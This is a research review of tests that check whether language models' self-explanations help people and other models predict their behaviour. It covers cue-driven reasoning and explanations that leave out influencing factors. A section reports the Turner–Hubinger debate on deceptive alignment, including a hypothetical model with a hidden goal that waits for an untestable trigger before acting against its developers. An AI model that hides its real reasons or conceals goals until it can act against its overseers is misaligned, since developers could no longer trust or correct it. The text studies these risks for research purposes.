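Picking the best classifier is also a different skill from predicting what a classifier will do. Someone may see that a classifier that relies on a dog's face is more reliable than one that relies on the grass, and still not know how either will label the next photograph. The researchers also selected photographs on which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so that anyone who understood the explanations could choose correctly. They acknowledge that explanations don't always reflect how a classifier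 works or contain enough information to choose between classifiers. People who had learned to favour sensible-looking explanations might therefore do much worse on photographs chosen at random.

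## Testing language models' explanations of themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, and a prediction test can show whether people learn much about the model from those explanations. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A test-taker predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question, first without the explanation and then with it.

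*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes one such case with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The changed question swaps the two groups, so that going straight on kills the women and swerving kills the men. The first answer alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 avoids swerving or spares women, but someone who has also read the explanation will predict that it goes straight on again. It swerved into the men. All five language models used as test-takers in the study got this case wrong after reading the explanation.

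The researchers collected only one answer to each question, and a language model may answer differently if asked again. But only the sex of the pedestrians had changed, so GPT-5.2 probably took it into account and left it out of its explanation.

### Which questions to ask next

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of test to language models' explanations. It uses a language model to write the follow-up questions and scores explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as its explanation would lead someone to expect. Generality is how varied those questions are. For the delivery robot, "each mud square adds 3 points" is more general than "it goes round the puddle outside the library" because it applies to many more maps.

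Chen and colleagues tested people only with the explanation, so a high precision score could just mean that the follow-up questions were easy. The 2026 studies also collect predictions made without the explanation.

The tests also use different kinds of questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects to one of the 2023 examples, in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the test-taker has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. No explanation about hummingbirds would include that, so a wrong prediction here is not evidence against the explanation.

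*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles, but helped less with predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test suits tasks based on skill better than tasks based on knowledge. A model's explanation of how it picked the main points of one article may help people predict how it will summarise another, but its explanation of why it recommended rest for a sprained ankle doesn't help them predict what it would suggest for a migraine.

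### What people learned from GPT-4's explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January, is the only 2026 study here that tested people. Its 28 volunteers were students, most of whom often used language models. They predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. GPT-4's explanations were either reasoning it had written step by step before answering (a "chain of thought") or justifications it had added afterwards.

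The researchers chose 50 questions and made seven follow-up questions for each. Three language models each wrote one, and the other four came from four kinds of edit to the original question. One edit changed an assumption behind the question. For example, "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" could become the same question in a world where the sea level is 4,000 metres higher. The other edits added a relevant fact, replaced the main term with a related one, or swapped a word like "all" for "some".

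People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with GPT-4's explanations. A difference this small could be chance, or could come from seeing each case a second time. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, so judging the explanations by people's confidence would greatly overrate them.

On the questions with a changed assumption, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so many people probably shared a wrong idea of how GPT-4 handles imaginary conditions. The explanations did little to correct this idea, perhaps because they were about the original question and rarely mentioned the changed condition. One participant noted that an explanation relied on "all conditions" aligning, and then couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737.

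People also wrote down how they reached each prediction. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion people could apply to the new question. In one case, the explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would not think many pupils were guaranteed lunch.

In other cases, a plausible explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. People had first relied on something simple, such as expecting the same answer again, but dropped it because of a detail in the explanation that didn't affect GPT-4's answer. For example, one participant wrote that the explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs" and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The researchers don't count such cases, but since the overall gain was only two points, the explanations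 may have caused nearly as many errors as they corrected.

### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June, compared models' own accounts with feature attributions, which can also be written as sentences. The researchers altered parts of a passage, measured how much the model's answer changed, and quoted the most influential part after the fixed words "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

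Three fairly small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A fourth, GPT-5 mini, was the test-taker and predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and a model could decline to answer those. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions:

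| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

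The order was much the same when another language model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted Llama's answers. Justifications that models wrote after answering, which are what a user gets by asking "why?", did much worse than a quoted sentence.

The rewritten attributions read more smoothly than the fixed sentences but helped much less. The researchers conclude that fluency doesn't make an explanation useful. The rewriting may also have lost information, since everything had to fit into one short sentence. Adding the most influential words to the most influential sentence cut the gain by up to half, which is harder to explain because the longer version still contained the whole sentence. Part of the gain may therefore depend on how GPT-5 mini responds to the wording.

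Some of the large gains from reasoning may come from facts about the passage that a model conveys when it reasons aloud, since these can help anyone answer the next question. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore had little to do with Llama in particular. This control takes little effort to run, and without it researchers could easily mistake help with the task for insight into the model.

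In one of the study's examples, the test-taker, GPT-5 mini, understood the passage but mispredicted the model's answer after reading its reasoning. The passage was about the Mongol court, where El Temür supposedly poisoned a man called Kusala at a banquet. The model stated this correctly in its reasoning. The next question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, who was at the same banquet. Without the reasoning, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". After reading it, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would decline to answer. The model answered "El Temür", so the first prediction was right. Accurate reasoning about one question can make a test-taker expect the model to be more careful on the next one than it is.

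### Decisions about patients and employees

The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are smaller than the largest of these, but they hold across many more models. The researchers tested 18, including leading ones from the start of 2026. Most cases were short descriptions of real records, and the model had to choose between two answers. For example, it might be given a patient's age, type of chest pain and blood pressure, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. For the follow-up question, the researchers picked another record from the same data that differed in at most two features, rather than inventing a change, so the new case was as realistic as the original.

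The five test-takers made predictions for all 7,000 pairs of cases, which came from seven collections. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains were equal to between 11% and 37% of the errors that test-takers made without explanations.

Among the six Qwen 3 models, larger ones gave more useful explanations, and the Gemma 3 models showed an upward trend too. But there was no clear trend among the proprietary models, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. More capable models may therefore be no better at explaining themselves beyond a modest level of capability.

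They also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. This is consistent with the June study, in which Llama's reasoning was also a better guide to Llama than to other models. But a model might explain itself better just because it brings the same assumptions and habits to its explanation and to the next patient, without having observed anything about its own workings.

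The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five test-takers to the wrong prediction. This happened on 15.1% of cases with the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% with GPT-5.2 and 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. The test-takers might have got some of these cases wrong even without the explanation, which would mean it failed to help but did no harm.

When models predicted people's income, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the follow-up case had a different level of education as when it had the same one, and about 1.25 times as common when the occupation differed. Changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference, although one might expect explanations to be most misleading about features such as race and sex, because developers train models not to discriminate. The models seem to have had most trouble describing how they used the features that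 mattered to the task.

### Planted cues and unexpected behaviour

If a prediction test can score explanations, developers can also use the scores to train better ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models' step-by-step reasoning. In their main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed question leaves it out. The training has four steps:

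1. The model answers both versions, and its reasoning on the version with the cue serves as the explanation.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say plainly whether the cue influenced it, until the simulator gets the answer right or ten attempts have failed.
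4. The researchers train the model to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that didn't.

The model may keep deferring to Stanford professors. The training rewards it only for saying so when it does and for not saying so when it doesn't.

On planted cues, training raised the simulator's score by 35 points. On general follow-up questions, such as one that asks for the least of something instead of the most, it added 2 points. These two figures aren't on the same scale, though. The second is ordinary accuracy. The first combines the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator catches with the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone:

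score = √(share caught × share correctly left alone)

Suppose the cue changed 20 answers out of 100. A simulator that correctly predicts 5 of those changes and predicts no others is right on 85 answers and scores √(0.25 × 1) = 50%. If it correctly predicts 15 of them, it is right on 95 answers and scores 87%. The 10 extra correct predictions raise its accuracy by 10 points and its score by 37. The gap between the two settings is therefore smaller than it looks from comparing 35 with 2, but probably still large.

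A planted cue is also easy to learn to report, because the researchers know the cause in advance and the model only has to mention it at the right times. Even then, what the models learned about cues in favour of an answer didn't carry over to cues against one.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system reads a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that produces random numbers from two values called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the numbers in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the values "a" and "b".

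Each such edit becomes a test case, in which the test-taker reads the conversation and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if its frequency rises or falls by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference is at most 15 points. The researchers leave out edits in between. The edits that don't change the behaviour are hard to rule out, because the agent tried only edits that seemed promising.

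They asked two Qwen models, one small and one very large, to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Five language models of varying strength then took the test with these explanations, which didn't help any of them. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on thousands of the agent's reports, which list the causes of a behaviour and the edits that revealed them. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker test-takers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The Qwen models had learned to name causes confidently and in detail, but those causes were often wrong.

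Three tools that read a model's internal activity did no better, since the test-taker, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits just as well without them.

When the researchers trained the same two Qwen models to say whether an edit would change their behaviour, the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversation. A separate experiment suggests that models don't learn this through special access to their own workings. The researchers trained the small Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size on identical data, first about one of them and then about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The researchers note, however, that such access might appear only with more training data.

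### Why the results differ

Every model's explanations helped on the tasks about patients and employees. On the task about unexpected behaviour, neither model's explanations helped until the researchers trained the models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the different results.

This seems likely, because a long conversation contains far more that could change than the nine features in a description of a heart patient. An explanation that names three or four important features has a good chance of covering whatever changes in the next patient, but an explanation can easily miss what changes in a conversation. In one of the study's examples, a small Qwen model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When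 the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, a change that someone who believed the reasoning would not have expected.

The researchers had also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. This made the test less likely to include cases where a model acted for an obvious reason, so the cases it did include were presumably the ones that models explain worst.

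The test-takers also started with less information in the patient cases, where they saw only a one-word answer before reading the explanation. In the unexpected-behaviour cases, they saw the model's whole response, which may already have contained much of what an explanation could add.

Weak models and strong test-takers are less likely reasons why the two Qwen models failed to explain their unexpected behaviour. Even the smallest model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave helpful explanations, though it has far fewer parameters than either of those Qwen models. And the untrained explanations of the unexpected behaviour helped neither weak nor strong test-takers.

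Hase and Potts come closest to a fair comparison. They used the same training method in both settings and got very different results. A direct test would have the same models explain both their answers about patients and their unexpected behaviour to the same test-takers. For now, a developer who finds that a model explains its loan decisions well has little reason to trust its explanation of why it made up a file name.

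### Can language models take the test for people?

Nearly all of these results come from tests in which language models made the predictions. Models are cheap to run and don't get tired, and a single model can make 7,000 predictions. But researchers usually want to know whether explanations help people.

Earlier automated tests had a more modest aim. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model and measured whether the teacher's explanations improved the imitation. The student sees explanations only during training, so they can't reveal the test answers. In *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues had one language model predict how another would behave in new situations. On average, none of the explanation methods they tried led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

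*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used a student model to check its other results. Only the models' step-by-step reasoning consistently made students better at imitating them. The quoted sentences did not, although they had helped GPT-5 mini a lot. Each comparison between the two methods rests on only three models, so the disagreement is weak evidence, but the methods may well measure different things. A student has to learn a pattern from many explanations, while GPT-5 mini had to use one explanation that it could see.

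A language model can also do well on these tests by doing the task itself instead of using the explanation. In September, Poché and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers after reading different kinds of explanation, only example cases, or only the names of the classes. The predictions mostly agreed across these conditions. On IMDB film reviews, the language models almost always gave the correct label, whatever they had read. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so the language models must have missed nearly all of its mistakes.

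Better explanations didn't produce better scores either. In one test, a classifier sorted short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's explanation of the class "dentist" used words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method's explanation had only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Scholarship", as evidence against that class. The language model scored 71.2% with either explanation.

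Explanations helped most on a collection of online comments with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where the language models couldn't easily work out the right label on their own. This fits the idea that the models use explanations only when the task is hard, but the researchers note that their results don't prove it. The explanations may just have contained little useful information.

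Besides hard tasks and a sham explanation to measure leakage, they recommend testing with several language models, preferably better ones, and reporting each model's results separately. Three of the four models they tried did slightly better with explanations, while the fourth, Llama-3.1 8B, did worse. They also recommend repeating each test often enough to get stable estimates.

The explanations in that study didn't come from the classifiers themselves, but the same problem could affect tests of self-explanations. A test-taker that ignores an explanation gains nothing from it, so the explanation looks less useful than it is. This can't account for the gains on patients and employees, but it might partly explain why Hase and Potts found only a small gain on general questions. They had tried to prevent the problem, though, by keeping only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed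 about the correct answer. A simulator that simply gave its own answer would therefore usually be wrong about the model's. Other researchers could do the same, provided they remember that the remaining questions are unusual.

The January study allows a comparison with people, because language models took the same kind of test. The table shows the people's accuracy on each kind of follow-up question, and how much GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning added to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two language models:

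| Follow-up question | People without explanation | People with explanation | Gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | +30.1 points |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +33.1 points |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | +30.0 points |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% | +30.7 points |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% | +21.5 points |
| Term replaced | 76% | 80% | +33.2 points |
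| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% | +31.1 points |

The language model seems to have learned about 15 times as much as the people. But it could reply that it was unable to predict the answer, which counted as wrong, while people had to choose yes or no. Averaged over the seven kinds of question, it made a prediction on 52% of cases without the reasoning and on 85% with it. Its predictions were right about 84% of the time without the reasoning and 86% with it.

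The language model's accuracy on the cases it skipped is unknown. If it could only have guessed on those cases, its accuracy would have risen from 68% to 81%, a gain of 13 points. If it would have been as accurate on them as on the others, the gain would have been about 2 points, the same as for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that explanations improved predictions for both people and language models. This is true of the averages, but the sizes of the gains can't be compared.

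On the cases that people also took, their predictions matched the language model's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random. Explanations improved people's predictions most when the follow-up question added a fact, but those were the questions where they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo least. This difference rests on six more correct answers out of 100, so it may be due to chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the researchers could have used the language model to predict which questions explanations would help people with.

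Low agreement on single cases would matter less if the same explanations helped both language models and people. But how much an explanation helps depends on which language model takes the test. In the January study, the weaker model gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, about 15. With the trained explanations of unexpected behaviour, weak test-takers gained and strong ones lost, so a developer deciding whether to use those explanations would approve or reject them depending on the language model tested. To find out which result holds for people, the developer would have to give some of the same cases to people, require an answer from everyone, and see which language model's gains come closest to theirs.

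## Does a correct prediction show understanding?

Suppose that people take the test themselves, with no language model standing in for them, and do well. A tester who concludes that they understand the model is reasoning roughly like this:

1. They predict the model's actions well on the tested cases.
2. The tested cases represent the cases that matter.
3. No shortcut, such as memorising the answers, explains their success.
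4. Therefore, they understand the model.

A critic can dispute any of the first three steps, or accept all three and still reject the conclusion, because predicting a model may not amount to understanding it. Other critics doubt that understanding is the right thing to measure, since people often want explanations so they can make better decisions.

### Knowing the rules without being able to apply them

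Someone may know all the robot's rules and still fail to predict its route on a large map, because there are too many routes to compare by hand. A ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 routes between opposite corners, even counting only those without detours.

Their failure means that a low score is poor evidence of ignorance, though it doesn't weaken the argument that correct predictions show understanding. A tester can use smaller maps or let a program do the arithmetic. For example, the person could enter the points for steps, mud and chargers, and the program would find the best route. Someone who knew the rules would then be right on a map of any size, while someone who entered 10 for mud instead of 3 would still make wrong predictions.

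Whether such help is fair depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats every claim of understanding as a claim that a system S understands a target T, and advises people to specify both. S might be a graduate alone or with pencil and paper. The framework is mainly about what machines understand, but the paper also applies it to people's understanding of machines. For the robot, S might be an engineer with a route-finding program or a pedestrian without one.

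### Cases that nobody can test

A random test can easily miss rare cases. Suppose the robot does something unusual on 1 map in 10,000. A random test of 300 maps has only a 3% chance of including such a map. If someone predicts all 300 correctly, the tester can be fairly confident that the person would be wrong on fewer than 1% of maps, but has learned almost nothing about whether the person can predict what the robot does on the unusual ones.

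If the tester suspects which maps are unusual, they can add some to the test. Otherwise, they can limit their conclusion. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing S or T when the evidence doesn't support the original claim. For example, the tester might claim only that someone understands how the robot chooses routes on ordinary maps.

Neither remedy is enough if the untested case is the one that matters most. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Evan Hubinger argued about such cases on an online forum. Turner had proposed a test for developers of powerful language models in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers who claimed to know that their model was safe would receive random prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and have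 to state the most likely next token and its probability without using other AIs. Turner suggested that they might have to pass the test at regular points during training before continuing.

Hubinger agreed that the important questions are about how a model will behave in new situations. But he saw no reason to think that people who can predict a model on testable cases could also predict it on the dangerous ones. Developers could do well on the testable cases just by becoming very good at predicting text from the web, which language models learn to imitate, or by training a similar model and watching what it does.

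Hubinger's main example was a superintelligent model with a hidden goal that acts as a near-perfect predictor of web text during training. Developers could predict its behavior by assuming it only predicts text, until it had a good opportunity to act against them. Testers may be unable to create such an opportunity. Hubinger compared the problem to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A model could, in principle, misbehave only when someone shows it those factors, which no tester could do.

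Turner accepted that his test would miss some conceivable models, but he doubted that training would produce them. He also thought that knowledge of web text would give developers only limited help, because predicting exact probabilities across many prompts would require them to model, at least implicitly, the parts of the network that produce those probabilities. His rules barred developers from relying on the similar model unless they had passed the test for it too. He admitted that this rule needed tightening, since someone may understand two systems separately but not understand what they do together.

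Hubinger replied that Turner's guess about training might be right, but that nobody should declare a model safe on that basis. Turner agreed and withdrew his claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deploying a powerful model, but kept the test as one tool among several. In March 2024, he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model would pretend to share its developers' aims.

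Hubinger's argument is hard to answer for cases that can't be tested. Two models could act identically in every situation that anyone can test, even though only one of them will later turn on its developers. Any set of predictions would get the same score on both, so the score can't help the developers work out which model they have. They would need other evidence, such as knowledge of what training tends to produce.

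Turner also suggested altering the activity inside the network and asking developers to predict the altered model's outputs. Knowing about web text would no longer be enough to pass, and the test could tell the two models apart if the alteration happened to affect the hidden goal. But developers would still have to think of the right alteration. Turner conceded that several algorithms might produce nearly the same probabilities, so even 200 accurate predictions might not show which one the model uses.

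### Memorising the answers

Someone who has memorised the robot's routes on 100 maps will do perfectly on a test that uses 20 of them. Testing them on new maps would normally reveal this, as it would reveal lucky guesses. But suppose the robot works on a small campus and will only ever use those 100 maps. The person can then predict everything it will ever do, and there are no new maps to test them on.

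Chen and colleagues discuss a similar example about machines. One system, LOOK-UP, predicts how far an object will have fallen after a given time by consulting a table of past measurements. Another, EQUATION, multiplies half the strength of gravity by the square of the time:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions on a test correctly, while EQUATION answers only 76% correctly because its formula ignores air resistance, which affects the measurements. One imaginary scientist, Dr Benchmark, concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another, Dr Decode, prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

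Who is right depends on what understanding is. On ability-based accounts, it is a set of abilities, such as predicting, solving problems or answering "what if" questions. On model-based accounts, it is having the right internal structure, such as an accurate mental model, and good performance is only evidence of that.

Someone who holds an ability-based account doesn't have to credit LOOK-UP with as much understanding as EQUATION. If the table has entries for one second and two seconds but nothing in between, LOOK-UP can't predict how far an object falls in 1.5 seconds. EQUATION can, so it has the broader ability. Lucky guessers lack the ability because they can't predict reliably. People who are right only because they don't know that two rules cancel out also lack it.

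If someone has memorised all 100 campus maps, the tester can change the robot instead of the map. The tester could ask which routes the robot would take if its designers reduced the penalty for mud from 3 points to 1. A person can work this out from the rules but not from memory of the old routes. According to Chen and colleagues, the philosopher James Woodward thinks that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer such questions. The robot's designers can check the answers by changing one number, but for a large neural network, someone would first have to find a change that people can interpret.

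### What a mental model adds

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend a model-based account of understanding. They say that people use the idea of understanding to find others they can trust or learn from. People want to know whether someone will succeed in unfamiliar situations, but a record of past successes is slow to collect and often covers only routine situations. Asking for an explanation or setting a hard problem is quicker.

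On their definition, a person understands a domain if they have a mental model that captures how its parts are related and that helps them to predict and compress the data. Compressing data means describing it more briefly without losing anything. Writing L for the length of a description in bits, a model M compresses the data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

The first term is the length of the model itself. The second is what someone would have to add to recover the data exactly, such as a list of exceptions. Suppose that the data are the robot's choices on 1,000 maps with two routes each. Listing the choices takes one bit per map, or 1,000 bits. Suppose also that it takes 400 bits to state all the robot's rules and 100 bits to state the belief that it takes the shortest route, which is right on 80% of the maps:

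| What the person has learned | Length of the model | Length of the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice by heart | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 bits |
| "It takes the shortest route" | 100 bits | 722 bits | 822 bits |
| All the rules | 400 bits | 0 | 400 bits |

The corrections in the second row are based on information theory, which shows that a rule that fails on one map in five needs about 0.72 bits of correction per map. The person who learned every choice by heart can predict all 1,000 but has compressed nothing, so on this definition they don't understand the robot's choices. The person who believes the robot takes the shortest route understands them a little. With only 100 maps, though, learning the choices by heart would take 100 bits, less than either rule, so the rules save bits only when there are more choices to predict.

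Queloz and Beckmann distinguish compression from understanding. A stenographer can shorten an astronomer's records by abbreviating common words without learning anything about the planets. They also accept that a mental model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's feel for a position. A courier who has worked alongside the robot for years may therefore understand it without being able to state any rules.

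Accurate prediction is one sign that someone has a mental model. Other signs are explaining the principle briefly, handling hard cases, answering "what if" questions, and making mistakes that follow a pattern. Each sign can mislead. For example, a person can get perfect marks in an exam without understanding the subject. If someone predicting a robot's actions goes wrong only where the robot should cross mud, their mental model probably has one faulty part. Someone whose mistakes have nothing in common may have no mental model at all.

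A mental model can also be wrong and still predict perfectly. Suppose someone believes that the robot minimises its travel time, that a mud square takes four minutes to cross and any other square takes one, and that the first charger lets it speed up and save three minutes. This person will predict every route correctly because these minutes match the robot's points exactly, even though the robot doesn't track time. But if engineers fitted wheels that crossed mud quickly, they would expect the robot to stop avoiding mud, and it would keep avoiding it. They understand which routes the robot prefers but are wrong about why.

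Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true. Chen and colleagues note that scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false, such as a surface without friction. Some conclude that a false description can be part of understanding, while others say it helps only because of what is true in it. The tester can leave this question open and report which predictions the person who believes in the clock got right, including the one about the wheels.

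Both accounts have weaknesses. Applying an ability-based account requires judging how far someone's ability extends beyond the tested cases, which is hard to do from the outside. A model-based account needs a definition of which internal structures count as understanding, and nobody can inspect a person's mental model directly. Chen and colleagues also point out that people would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravity understands it, even if a brain scan showed that the person had stored the law correctly.

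The two accounts lead to similar tests because both require varied cases, either to see how far an ability extends or as evidence of a mental model. Testers who think understanding is a mental model have more reason to ask how people reached their predictions. The accounts differ on the person who knows all the rules but can't find the cheapest route on a large map. If understanding is a mental model, this person understands how the robot chooses. If it is an ability, the tester has to decide which ability matters, because this person can explain the robot's choices but can't predict them on such maps.

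### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Many people who use AI don't need to predict its output, because they can see it. A doctor reading an AI's diagnosis needs to know whether to believe it. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 patients, each of whom either has a disease or doesn't. One doctor can predict all 100 diagnoses but can't tell which are wrong, so they accept them all and are right about 80 patients. Another doctor can predict only 70 of the diagnoses but recognises 10 of the 20 mistakes, corrects those and accepts the rest, and so is right about 90 patients. A prediction test would rank the first doctor higher, even though the second is right about more patients.

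Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared prediction tasks with real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). According to Liao, Zhang and colleagues in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), the 2020 study found that tests of how well people can simulate an AI's output are a poor guide to success in real tasks. One reason is that these tests don't capture what users need explained, and another is that people may process explanations differently when they have a decision to make.

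Liao and colleagues give uncertainty as an example. People who decide with an AI's help need to know when it is likely to be wrong, but a simulation test doesn't measure whether an explanation conveys this. They suggest asking people directly whether a given output is uncertain. This task is still simplified, but it is closer to what the doctor has to do.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging explanations entirely by the decisions they improve. They list predicting a model's output among the measures researchers use in place of an explanation's real purpose. In their framework, the evaluator first specifies what the person making the decision can do, what they don't know, and how good each outcome would be. In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0,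 and no biopsy scores 0.5.

The evaluator then calculates three values:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case. It is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all of that information, minus the score of one who knows only how common each outcome is.
- The complementary value is the part of this information that people's own decisions don't already reflect.
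- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

In the biopsy example, which used hospital records and chest X-rays, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the decision-maker would score without looking at any patient's information. If the value had been close to zero, testing explanations on this decision would have had little point.

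Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's output. A program calculates the explanation from those two things, so the explanation adds no information about the patient. Explanations can therefore help only because real people don't use all the information they have.

They used the framework to reanalyse two experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table shows how explanations changed the accuracy of people's decisions, with 95% intervals for the hotel reviews:

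| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Highlighted words | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| Hotels | Two similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Hotels | Randomly highlighted words | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Books | Four kinds | Between 0 and +1 point |
| Beer | Four kinds | Between −2 and 0 points |

Without explanations, people were bad at spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had plenty of room to improve. For the books and beer, nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

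That is plausible, but the researchers already knew the results of both experiments, and two is a small number. They also had to group similar reviews to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, so the estimates depend partly on the grouping. The random highlights are harder to explain, because they conveyed nothing about how the AI worked yet helped nearly as much as the real ones. Some of the real highlights' benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with understanding the AI. An evaluator who cares only about decisions could accept this, but one who wants to know whether people understood the AI would need another test.

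### When prediction is the goal

Sometimes a person's decision depends directly on what the model will do. A pedestrian has to judge whether the delivery robot will come through the crossing. A job applicant may want to know whether a company's screening software will reject them before they spend a day on the application. Hubinger and Turner's developers want to know what a model will do once it is in use. For these people, prediction is itself the goal, and it may not matter whether they rely on a mental model or a good memory. Someone who meets the robot only at one crossing could manage by remembering what it does there, as long as nothing changes.

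The framework of Guo and colleagues also covers this situation. The person doesn't know the model's action, M(x), and makes a prediction, p(x). If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is the simulatability of the model for that person. The behavioural value of an explanation is then how much the explanation raises this average, as long as it doesn't reveal the action.

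Real mistakes are rarely all equally serious. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 point for waiting at the crossing, 100 for a collision, and none for crossing safely. One pedestrian is wrong 5% of the time when they predict that the robot will stay away, and they can't tell when. They would lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average by crossing, so they should always wait. Another pedestrian is wrong just as often, but knows that it happens only when it rains. They can wait when it's raining and rely on their predictions the rest of the time. An ordinary prediction test would give both pedestrians the same score, even though only the second can safely act on their predictions.
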